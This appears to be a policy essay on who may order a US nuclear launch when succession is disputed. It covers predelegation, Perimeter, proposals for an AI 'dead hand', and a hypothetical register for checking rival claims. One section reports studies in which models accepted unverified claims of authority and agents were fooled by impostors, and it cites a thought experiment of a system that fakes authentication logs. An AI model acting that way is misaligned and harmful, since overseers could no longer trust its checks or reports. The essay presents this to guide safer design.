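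Johnson approved the revision the next day. The Pentagon briefed the commanders on 4 November. It also gave rules to those with the most nuclear weapons for passing on their "personal authority" if they could not act themselves. Burr could not establish what a "limited response" meant, or why the government had waited until the last months of Johnson's presidency to fix something so dangerous.

The changes made a disaster much less likely but gave the generals more to decide. Under the old orders, a commander needed to know only that the United States was under attack and the president was gone. He now also had to work out who had attacked, whether the attack was deliberate, and how large a response would be enough, possibly after losing the command center where he would normally get that information.

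### Whether predelegation has ended

Nobody outside the government can say whether or when predelegation ended. Johnson's staff passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's incoming adviser, but the public record does not show whether Nixon changed the policy. The secret orders that officials described after the Reagan shooting suggest that some delegation continued into the 1980s. After the first documents were released in 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that a White House official would not comment and that other sources said some elements of predelegation still existed. Burr wrote in 2012 that the answer was still not on the public record.

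The policy of sole authority does not rule out advance permission to launch, because a commander acting on that permission would be using authority the president had given him. The broad Cold War permissions have probably ended. Since the Carter and Reagan administrations, the government has put more effort into keeping a lawful successor alive and in contact, which removes much of the need for a general to act alone. A narrow permission for a case such as the destruction of Washington could still exist, known only to a small group.

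### Britain's sealed letters

On taking office, each British prime minister handwrites a letter with the same instructions to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, one of which is always on patrol. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if an attack has destroyed the British government and he can reach neither the prime minister nor the deputy the prime minister has chosen for nuclear decisions. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

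No British prime minister's letter of last resort has been published. The historian Peter Hennessy and others have described the choices as retaliating, holding fire, letting the commander use his own judgment, or putting the submarine under an ally's command. This delegation is narrower than Eisenhower's, because the prime minister can decide personally and leave the commander only to confirm that the conditions for opening the letter have been met. One reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

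When power changes hands in peacetime, a submarine on patrol cannot collect the new prime minister's letter, so it presumably keeps the old one until it returns. For weeks, the orders in its safe could be those of a former prime minister.

Britain also has no statutory order of succession for a prime minister. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care with Covid-19 in April 2020, his foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, stood in for him. When asked who was now responsible for nuclear weapons, a minister said there were protocols but he could not discuss them. The deputy chosen for nuclear decisions may have known exactly what to do, but an officer relying on public information would not have known who that deputy was.

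American submarine crews, unlike British ones, need a code from shore to fire their missiles. A president who wanted to leave them a letter like the British prime minister's would also have to leave the unlocking codes on board, giving up a safeguard against a rogue crew.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union addressed the same problem with Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which went into service in 1985. The system monitored for the destruction of the leadership and would then transfer the launch decision to people in a bunker. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it and later described it to American researchers and journalists, including Nicholas Thompson of *Wired* and David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race.

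In Thompson's 2009 account, Perimeter worked in four steps.

1. In a crisis, a senior official switched it on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground shocks, flashes and radiation.
3. If they found them, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff, the high command in Moscow, still worked.
4. If the links were dead, it gave launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.

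Those officers could then launch command rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

A leader therefore had to activate Perimeter, and the bunker crew had to decide to fire. Yarynich said that Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version but that the leadership rejected it. His account deserves some caution because he is the main witness and was proud of the design. A Russian general confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but outsiders cannot check whether the crew still makes the final decision.

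Yarynich argued that Perimeter made the world safer because a Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could wait, knowing that the missiles would still launch if the attack was real and killed him. This is a good argument for any arrangement that works after the leader's death, but a weaker defense of keeping the system secret, because American planners who had never heard of Perimeter could still hope that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation.

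Perimeter also operated without regard to who the lawful leader was. If communication from Moscow stopped, it gave launch authority to whoever was on shift, who might have been a minister sent there for the crisis or a junior officer. If two rivals had been fighting for control of the General Staff's telephones, the links would still have worked, and Perimeter would not have transferred that authority.

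### The 2019 proposal for an American version

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (*War on the Rocks*, August 2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught or researched nuclear strategy, proposed an American AI system that "detects, decides, and directs" the forces by itself, using responses decided in advance. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles would soon leave a president too little time to learn of an attack, choose a response and send the order, and that better warning might not restore enough time.

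Yarynich described the Soviet Perimeter system as helping to establish that nobody was in charge and then leaving the launch to people. Lowther and McGiffin's system would go further by acting when the president was slow to decide, even if he was alive and in contact.

The proposal drew quick criticism. Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine that the idea "should remain a dead issue." Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and wanted the military to use much more AI, said nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

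The critics had the better case. Nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks on which to train or test such a system, and an enemy, a software fault or an unusual natural event could produce signals unlike any it was trained on. A person can distrust a warning that makes no political sense, such as one of a full-scale attack in a quiet week. A president who misses the first few minutes can still retaliate after riding out the attack. Lowther and McGiffin are right that warning time may shrink, but a slower decision by a surviving official seems safer than a faster one by a machine.

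Their system would also have to hold a particular president's instructions. A vice president who became acting president might want different ones, and somebody would have to load them. If the president and vice president each claimed power and sent different instructions, the designers would need to have decided in advance whose instructions the system would accept. An automatic response removes the phone call in which a duty officer authenticates the president, but someone would still have to decide who is entitled to give the orders.

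### What US policy now lets AI do

American policy keeps AI out of the decision to launch but allows it in much of the supporting work. Officials want it mainly for sorting warning data, protecting communications and helping planners compare options. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could give leaders information faster but that people should still make the decisions.

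Congress made this approach law in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls it the first US law on AI in nuclear weapons systems and says it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while keeping final authorization "firmly under human control." Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, and its summary is a little stronger than the text, which makes it policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Those safeguards include the checking of messages from "command authorities" and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The following year's act added many rules on military AI, but none of the provisions selected in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence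 Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) concerns nuclear command.

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and set up no way to verify compliance. The statement still has some value, since a government that later automated the decision would be breaking its leader's public promise.

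The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 started the process of revising it, but *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) still cited the 2023 directive in mid-September.

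That article covered a hearing at which Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told members of Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She was describing conventional strikes in Ukraine, where AI had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. Her point applies with more force to a president who has only minutes to make a decision he has never practised under real pressure. If software determines which warnings he sees and which options come first, he may formally decide without being able to question what he is told. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that small changes in the input can greatly change such software's output, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct why.

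Two bills in the Senate would turn parts of this policy into firm prohibitions. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* on 8 June. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to remove a human from any step critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. It would also require unmanned weapons that lose communications to stop choosing new targets. Under Perimeter, lost communications were instead grounds for releasing the weapons.

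Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. An earlier section of the bill lists both among the uses that a senior official must approve before deployment, which suggests that they could be approved. The ban presumably prevails, but the drafters should remove the contradiction. The Pentagon could still use AI for other nuclear command tasks after testing, legal review and notice to Congress.

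The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 is a more likely route into law than either bill alone. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's version to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The House narrowly passed its own version on 22 July. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier by 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

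Congress entered December without a final act. *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) reported on 28 November that members were still negotiating the text. Defense Daily reported in *Kaine* that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defense spending. The current spending deadline is 11 December. If the two houses don't agree before this Congress ends on 3 January, the new Democratic majorities will have to start again. Section 1638 stays in force in the meantime.

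### Which human the rules require

All these texts want a person to make or carry out the decision. They differ in which person they mention.

| Text | Status | Person it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Law | The president, and the people who carry out the president's decision |
| Biden–Xi statement | Political commitment | Any human |
| 2023 autonomy directive | Pentagon policy, with a revision in progress | Commanders and operators |
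| Schiff's bill | Introduced | The president, and a human in the chain that informs and executes the decision |
| Gillibrand's bill | Introduced | An "accountable human decision-maker" or chain of them |

None of these provisions identifies the right person when two people claim the president's powers. "The President" in section 1638 and Schiff's bill must include an acting president, or the rules would stop working during every Section 3 transfer. But the Constitution and the succession law determine who is president or acting president, and the dispute would have started over how they apply.

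This is a reasonable way to write a law about AI. Congress should not settle the order of succession in a clause about software, and a ban on automated launch is useful even if it does nothing else. But it would not prevent a human from obeying the wrong person in a contested Section 4 transfer. If the president and the vice president both called the Pentagon, and a colonel wrongly accepted the president's order and sent it by hand, he would have obeyed someone with no right to command him. He would still have complied with all five texts, because humans made and executed the decision without AI.

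Gillibrand's bill comes closest to dealing with such a case. It would require procedures for "elevating uncertainty" to other people for review, and would let the responsible person pause or override an AI system. But unlike operators in most military work, a duty officer who doesn't know which caller is the president has no undisputed superior to ask, and the bill doesn't name anyone else.

Schiff's bill would also restrict the evidence software could gather about the claimants. As worded, it would bar the Pentagon from using AI to infer anyone's emotional state or disability status, and in most cases from using it to track the location of anyone in the United States. These clauses protect ordinary people from surveillance but make no exception for a president. The Pentagon could not lawfully use AI to judge from a president's voice whether he was fit to serve, and might not be allowed to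 use it to find out whether he was in the hospital.

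## How an automated system could check rival claims to launch authority

Suppose the president and the vice president both call the Pentagon, each claiming the other has no right to give orders. Software could help the colonel who takes the calls if its job is narrow. It would collect evidence about who holds the president's powers and return one of three answers: the caller is the lawful holder, the caller is not, or the evidence is inconclusive. It would never choose a target, judge whether a strike is wise, or send an order. People would still run the decision conference and write the launch message.

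Public accounts of US nuclear command describe no software that checks rival claims to launch authority, so such a system is hypothetical. It would fit the US policy of leaving nuclear decisions to people. Most of its work would be record-keeping and cryptography, which do not need AI.

Even a narrow checker would have a lot of power, because an answer of "not settled" could stop a launch just as a veto would. Its designers would have to decide in advance what the colonel should do if he gets that answer.

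### Five rules for rival claims

Designers could choose among at least five rules. One relies on attesters, people or offices whose signed statements the system accepts as evidence of who holds authority.

| Rule | Best case | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Obey whoever has valid codes | An attack has cut off everyone who could vouch for the caller | The codes are with someone who has lost the right to use them |
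| Obey the last registered holder | Power passed on schedule and somebody recorded it | The register is out of date, or the wrong people control it |
| Hold until enough attesters agree | Two people claim power and nothing is urgent | Missiles are coming and nobody can reach the attesters |
| Require both claimants | One claimant wants to start a war | One claimant has no right to a say, or neither has |
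| Refer to named officials | The facts are ones that nobody planned for | The officials are missing or have taken sides |

Accepting orders from whoever has valid codes is closest to present practice, as far as outsiders can tell. This requires only a caller, a code card and the command center's copy of the codes, so a successor who has lost touch with everyone else can still give an order. In a dispute, though, the system would accept orders from anyone with a working card, even a president whose cabinet has just declared him unfit.

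A register of who holds launch authority shifts any dispute back to when someone made the entry and there may have been time to check it. If the president dies suddenly, the vice president becomes president immediately, but the register still lists the dead president until someone changes it.

A system could require both claimants to give the same order. If one of the two must be the lawful holder of launch authority, that order is valid whichever of them holds it. But the rule also rewards false claims, because anyone who gets himself treated as a claimant can veto the real president's orders.

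Referring the question to named officials resembles what a decision conference might do informally now. The officials who know most about a dispute over the presidency, such as the attorney general and other cabinet members, also have the most at stake in it.

### A register with numbered entries

Programmers have a good way to handle a problem like that of a president who has handed over his powers, then wakes up in hospital and orders a strike. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that receives temporary permission to change a shared file, along with the number 33. The program freezes, and its permission expires. A second program then receives permission and the number 34, and changes the file. When the first program resumes, it tries to make its change using number 33, but the storage system rejects the request because it has already processed one numbered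 34.

A register of office could work the same way. It would issue the next number each time the president's powers passed to someone, and each set of codes would work only with its own number. A president who goes into surgery as number 70 hands over to the vice president, who becomes number 71. If the president wakes up and reads from his old card, the command center rejects the order because 70 is out of date, and nobody has to find the card or decide whether he is lying. Once he sends Congress the declaration reclaiming his powers, he becomes number 72 and gets new codes.

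This only works if the people receiving the order know about the newer number. Kleppmann stresses that the storage system has to check the numbers itself. If an attack destroyed the Pentagon before an airborne command post had received number 71, the post would accept an order issued under number 70. New entries would have to reach every command post quickly, and a post that had been out of contact would have to assume it might have missed one.

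The numbers also have to come from one sequence. Kleppmann points out that a counter on one computer is lost if that computer fails, while counters on several computers get out of sync. A political dispute would be worse, because the president's staff and the vice president's staff could each keep a register and issue their own number 71.

### Expiry times

An entry could also carry an end time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on giving AI agents verifiable identities, gives a formal rule for permissions that people grant to such agents. A permission holds at a given moment only if its owner granted it, the moment falls between the start and end times, and nobody has revoked it.

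An entry's end time works well for the 20 January handover, because the Constitution fixes the hour when a term ends. It is less useful for a Section 3 transfer, because nobody knows exactly when a president under anesthesia will wake up and reclaim his powers. Making every entry expire daily unless someone renews it would quickly disable a lost card, but it would also let an enemy prevent a living president from ordering a launch by cutting the link that renews his entry.

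Clocks and networks are also less reliable than they look. Kleppmann mentions a failure at the software company GitHub that delayed messages for about 90 seconds. He explains that a clock can jump by minutes when someone corrects it, and that checking for expiry just before acting doesn't help if the delay comes after the check. He advises using clocks only to decide how long to wait, and relying on the rising numbers to stop stale requests.

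### How many attesters must agree

If one official makes the entries, an enemy or a faction needs to deceive, threaten or kill only that person. Spreading the job among several attesters removes that weakness, but they may disagree and some may lie.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how hard it is to resolve conflicting reports among only three parties. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants. One receives "attack," but the other tells him the order was "retreat." The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander sent different orders or the other lieutenant is lying. The Pentagon would have the same problem if a registrar told it and Strategic Command who held launch authority, and Strategic Command then reported a different name. The paper proves that with unsigned messages, a group can tolerate *m* traitors only if it has at least 3*m*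 + 1 members.

An attester can add a digital signature to a statement using a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it. A lieutenant can then no longer misreport what the commander told him. Lamport and colleagues proved that if nobody can forge signatures, the loyal members can agree however many traitors there are.

But that proof assumes that people can tell when a message is missing. During an attack, a silent attester may be dead, refusing to answer, or trying to answer on a phone that doesn't work. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) covers networks that can delay messages for an unknown time. In those networks, if *f* attesters may be false, the minimum is again 3*f* + 1 attesters, even with signatures.

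The reasoning takes three steps.

1. With *n* attesters, the system cannot wait for all of them, because the *f* false ones may never reply. It has to be able to decide after *n* − *f* replies.
2. The silent attesters may be honest people with broken phones. In that case, all *f* false attesters are among those who did reply, and only *n* − 2*f* of the replies are honest.
3. The honest replies must outnumber the false ones, so *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*. That means *n* must be greater than 3*f*, and the smallest such number is 3*f* + 1.

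To tolerate two false attesters, the system therefore needs seven attesters in total, and five must agree. Even if both false attesters are among those five, the other three are honest.

Requiring five matching signatures also prevents the register from giving the same number to two people. Suppose five attesters sign for the president as number 71 and five sign for the vice president as number 71. There are only seven attesters, so at least three must have signed for both. At most two attesters are false, so at least one of those three is honest. But an honest attester signs only one name for each number, so this cannot happen. If four signatures were enough, the two groups might share only one attester, who could be false.

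| False attesters tolerated | Attesters needed | Number who must agree | Smallest overlap between two agreeing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The command center could store the five signatures separately. Alternatively, engineers could split one signing key into seven shares so that any five attesters, but no fewer, can together produce a single valid signature. The single signature is shorter and easier to check over a poor link, but ordinary versions of this scheme do not show which five people took part. Congress and the courts would want to know that in a dispute over the presidency.

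The safeguard against false claims also makes the system easier to disable with an attack. If an attack kills three of the seven attesters, the remaining four can never register a successor. The attesters would therefore have to live and work far apart, and each would need an alternate.

The arithmetic is also valid only if attesters make errors independently. Castro and Liskov recommend running each computer with different software, a different password and a different administrator, so that one fault doesn't disable them all. It is harder to make people independent, because a false rumour about the president, like the 1981 rumour that Jim Brady was dead, could lead five honest attesters to sign the same false statement.

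According to the Congressional Research Service, the attack-warning network draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared sensors. As a partial safeguard, a register could likewise require statements from two attesters, one who has seen the president and one who has received the legal document.

An enemy might block attesters' messages instead of corrupting the attesters. Castro and Liskov warn that in some older designs, an attacker could delay messages from honest computers until the others excluded those computers as faulty, and that this is generally easier than taking control of a computer. Similarly, an enemy could jam the phones of three attesters until their alternates took over.

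### Why a familiar voice is weak evidence

Attesters should sign their statements because anyone can now fake a phone call from them. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) warns that impostors have used AI-generated voices since at least 2023 to pose as White House officials, cabinet members and members of Congress. According to TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*, someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress in June 2025, and left voicemails for at least two of them. Help Net Security's *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (2026) reports that the FBI warned of fake voices again before the 2026 midterm elections, this time imitating candidates and government bodies.

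In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a cheap commercial service and tested how well the clones fooled listeners. When 304 listeners heard a real recording and a clone of the same person, about 80 percent of the time they judged that both voices belonged to one person. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They caught about 61 percent of the clones, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but they also called about a third of the real voices fake.

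The second error matters just as much for a duty officer, because learning to distrust his ear may protect him from an impostor but may also lead him to reject the real president. The experiment does not match his situation exactly, since its clips averaged about five seconds and the speakers were strangers, while an officer has heard the president many times. Listeners also did better with longer clips. But the clips were recordings, and a fraudster can now change his voice during a live conversation, as Duffy (2026) explains in *AI 'voice cloning' scams are on the rise*.

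A cloned voice would not pass the code check, so it could not order a launch by itself. But before that check, someone could use one in a fake call to announce that the Speaker has resigned or that the president has taken back his powers. The FBI advises looking up the person's number independently and calling back. This works if the attester has ten minutes to spare, but not if the attester can't be reached.

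Confirmation from a second person is not much protection either. US prosecutors have charged three men over an alleged $129 million fraud, described in Lebanon24's *من المكالمات المزيفة إلى تحويلات بالملايين.. تفكيك مخطط احتيال بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. In the alleged scheme, a caller who sounded like the chief executive referred employees to an outside lawyer for the details. The lawyer, who seemed to confirm the instruction, was also an impostor.

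### Whether an AI model could judge the claims

Recent experiments give designers good reasons not to have a language model question both callers, read the documents and name the president, even if they hope that would avoid most of this.

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the unsupported claim. The researchers then asked the models to check the claim by questioning the user, and gave detailed technical answers but no credentials.

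| Model | Response to the request for a test | Verdict on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to set one | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Tested knowledge, and said that this could not prove identity | Cannot verify |
| Qwen | Wrote and graded its own test | Verified |
| Mistral | Wrote and graded its own test | Verified |
| Llama | Wrote and graded its own test | Accepted the claim |

Qwen, Mistral and Llama had no staff list or other independent record to check the answers against. Abbas and Xu report one outcome for each model, which shows that the failure happens but not how often, and they used an old version of Llama. Still, the parallel with launch authority is uncomfortable, because a former president could answer almost any question about the job that a model might invent.

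The models stayed within their permissions even after getting the user's identity wrong. Qwen and Mistral said that the user's new status gave him no extra access, and Llama still refused to hand over server names and keys, although it claimed to see internal settings that it probably couldn't. A system that checks launch authority would have no separate limit on access, because its verdict about the caller would determine whether the caller has permission. Abbas and Xu conclude that identity has to come from a separate security component and never from the conversation.

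In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an AI agent that had turned away an impostor accepted him in a new private channel after he changed his display name to its owner's. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that when AI agents summarize a case for one another, they often keep the claim that someone is authorized but weaken or drop the warning that nobody has checked it, and approvals of risky actions then rise sharply. People also pass on unchecked claims as fact. In 1981 Edwin Meese said in a phone call that Caspar Weinberger had command authority, and the claim soon circulated in the Situation Room as settled. *Silence Is Endorsement* recommends labeling each claim "verified" or "unverified" in a fixed data field and checking that the field survives every handover.

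*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical nuclear command system that shows its operators perfect logs of secure authentications while its internal processes move toward a launch. This is an untested thought experiment, but it suggests a precaution that is easy to follow. The system that handles an order should not also produce the only proof that somebody checked it.

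None of these studies tested whether a model can tell who holds an office after a death, a contested declaration or the end of a term. A model could reasonably help with smaller jobs, such as locating attesters or noticing that a document is missing a signature, as long as its opinion doesn't count as evidence.

### What signatures cannot prove

Five valid signatures prove that five attesters made the same statement, but not that the statement is true or that a transfer of power was lawful. Lamport and his colleagues acknowledged a similar limit. They wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but wrote that this goal was hard to formalize because it required defining a bad plan, which they did not try to do.

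Safeguards against false attesters work much better for events than for legal conclusions. Attesters can say whether and when the vice president sent a declaration, and which department heads signed it. But seven honest lawyers could split four to three on whether a president regains his powers as soon as he objects to a transfer under Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment. The safeguards don't help in that case because none of the lawyers is lying.

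Somebody must then write the rule for determining from those events who holds launch authority. Whoever writes it must decide questions that lawyers still dispute, such as whether acting secretaries count as department heads and whether the Speaker can be next in line after the vice president. It would be better for Congress to decide these questions openly than for a contractor to decide them in software, but a court could still find later that Congress had got the Constitution wrong.

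The attesters would gain political power. Because a new entry would need five of the seven attesters, any three could block it. A president who had appointed three loyal attesters could keep a valid Section 4 transfer out of the register, and his codes would continue to work. Any five could also register a successor while a healthy president was still in office. Congress might balance the group between the parties and branches, but every appointment would still become a fight over who could hold up a change of president.

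The Constitution also gives these people no say. A vice president becomes acting president when the officials send their declaration, whether or not five attesters have signed anything. The register can therefore only be evidence of who holds power. If the command center treated it as the source of that power, a clerical delay could lock out a lawful acting president.

### The cost of each mistake

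Often the evidence will leave some doubt, and the officer has to know how much doubt is acceptable. Let *p* be the probability that the caller is the lawful holder. If the officer obeys, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that he carries out an order from someone with no right to give it. Call the cost of that wrongful launch *W*. If he refuses, there is a chance of *p* that he blocks a lawful order. Call the cost of that wrongful refusal *F*. Obeying has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pF*, which rearranges to:

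*p* > *W* / (*W* + *F*)

If a wrongful launch is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the officer should obey only if *p* is above 0.9. This ratio and the other numbers below are illustrative. Nobody can measure how bad either error would be, so officials would have to choose a ratio as a matter of policy, long before any dispute.

| Illustrative situation | Cost of a wrongful launch | Obey only if *p* exceeds |
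|---|---|---|
| No attack, and waiting costs almost nothing | 99 times *F* | 0.99 |
| A tense crisis | 9 times *F* | 0.9 |
| A confirmed attack, with forces at risk | Equal to *F* | 0.5 |

The two costs have to concern only authority, not the merits of the strike. If designers lowered *F* whenever an order looked foolish, the system would be judging the order, which is outside its task.

A confirmed attack raises *F*, because if a lawful order is refused, the attack may destroy missiles and bombers the country could have used to respond, or kill the lawful holder before anyone clears up the doubt. It probably raises *F* less than people assume, because submarines at sea would survive and could still respond after an hour spent checking.

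Warnings can also be wrong. Suppose *W* is 9, and *F* is 1 in peacetime and 9 in a real attack. If the officer thinks the warning is equally likely to be real or false, the average value of *F* is 5. The threshold is then 9/14, or about 0.64, compared with 0.5 if he were certain the warning was real.

The formula applies to one caller at a time, so it needs an extra rule when there are two. If *F* were four times *W*, the threshold would drop to 0.2. A vice president with a 0.7 chance of being the lawful holder and a president with a 0.3 chance would both exceed it, and the officer might carry out contradictory orders. The officer should consider only the caller with the stronger claim, and obey that caller only if that caller's probability exceeds the threshold.

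An enemy could exploit a rule that withholds launch whenever *p* is below 0.9. It could create enough doubt to push *p* down to 0.85, perhaps with a faked resignation or some jammed phones, and then attack, without having to impersonate the president or steal a card. In Lamport and colleagues' algorithm, a lieutenant who receives no order retreats by default, but a country that relies on retaliation to deter attacks would help its attacker by doing nothing.

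Lowering the threshold during a confirmed attack removes most of that incentive. But it also gives someone with a doubtful claim a reason to fake a warning, so the confirmation should come from independent sensors and never from either claimant. The system could also make doubt harder to create by ignoring any rival claim without a signed legal document, such as a declaration already sent to Congress. A phone call or video alone would then not change *p*.

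### Three trial runs

The three cases below test the rules on an unconscious president, a contested transfer and a scheduled handover.

| Rule | 5 p.m. on 30 March 1981 | Day two of a Section 4 dispute | Noon on 20 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey valid codes | Obeys anyone with a matching code, but Reagan cannot call | Obeys both claimants, in whatever order they call | Obeys the former president if nobody has cancelled his codes |
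| Obey the registered holder | Names Reagan, who cannot answer | Names the vice president if the register is up to date | Changes to the new president on time |
| Hold for attesters | Confirms that Reagan is still president | Holds unless five attesters sign | Names the new president from statements signed in advance |
| Require both claimants | Accepts a joint order from Bush and Weinberger | Stops either from acting alone, even to retaliate | Gives a former president a veto |
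| Refer to officials | Might prompt a transfer of power | Consults people who have taken sides | Adds a delay for no benefit |

On the afternoon of 30 March 1981, Reagan lawfully held launch authority but was unconscious. A rule requiring both claimants to agree works worst in this case. Some officials thought Weinberger had command and others looked to Bush, so a system might have treated the two men as the claimants and accepted an order they gave together. Neither had any right to give that order unless Reagan had secretly delegated the power.

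The register gives the correct answer, but it leaves nobody able to order a launch. The cost formula doesn't change this. Even if missiles had been on the way, Bush's chance of being the lawful holder would have been close to zero, because nobody had transferred power to him. If Reagan had signed secret delegations, the register would have had to include them to avoid rejecting an order he had authorized.

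The officials needed a push that afternoon to transfer power. Castro and Liskov's computers have a way to prompt such a transfer among themselves. They take turns as leader in numbered periods, and if the leader seems to have failed, the others move to the next period and a new leader. Software should never replace a president automatically, because replacing a healthy one by mistake would be a coup, whereas replacing a healthy computer by mistake does little harm, since any of the others can do its job. But software could alert the vice president and the department heads that the registered holder had not answered for ten minutes and that nobody else could lawfully act. In 1981, such an alert could have reached Bush during his flight.

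On the second day of a dispute under Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, the vice president and most of the cabinet have declared the president unable to serve, and he has replied that he is able. On the better reading of the amendment, the vice president holds launch authority during the four days allowed for a second declaration. The register should therefore give her the next number when the officials send their first declaration. The president's reply alone should not give him a new number. He would get one if no second declaration came in that time, or if Congress did not back the vice president.

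Suppose, again for illustration, that lawyers had agreed beforehand that this reading is about 85 percent likely to be right. The vice president would then have a 0.85 chance of holding launch authority, and the president 0.15. With no attack under way and a threshold of 0.9, neither could order a launch. That seems a good result, because neither should start a nuclear war during such a dispute. If sensors confirmed an attack and the threshold dropped to 0.5, the vice president could retaliate but the president still could not.

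The attesters would do less well. If three of the seven preferred the president's reading, the system would hold for as long as the dispute lasted, which could be 27 days. They would be more useful if they attested only to whether the declarations had been sent and who had signed them. But if the majority depended on an acting secretary, those facts would not settle the dispute, and the estimate of 85 percent would be too high.

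The register is best suited to an ordinary inauguration. Attesters can sign the new president's entry days ahead, with a start time of noon on 20 January, and the old entry expires at the same moment. The system needs a rule for orders in transit at noon. If the outgoing president gives an order at 11:59 and it reaches an airborne command post at 12:01, the post has to know which time counts. The sensible choice is the time at which the command center authenticated him, according to the center's clock. The message would have to include that time, or the post could reject a lawful order because of a slow link.

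If two candidates both take the oath, the expiry time still helps somewhat. The outgoing president's entry ends at noon, so if he is one of the candidates, he needs a new one. The attesters would look for a public act that settled who had won, normally the count of electoral votes in Congress. If Congress had not finished the count, or if the candidates disputed it, five honest attesters might have no settled result to sign. The system would then have to report at noon, a time every foreign government knows in advance, that the question was unsettled.
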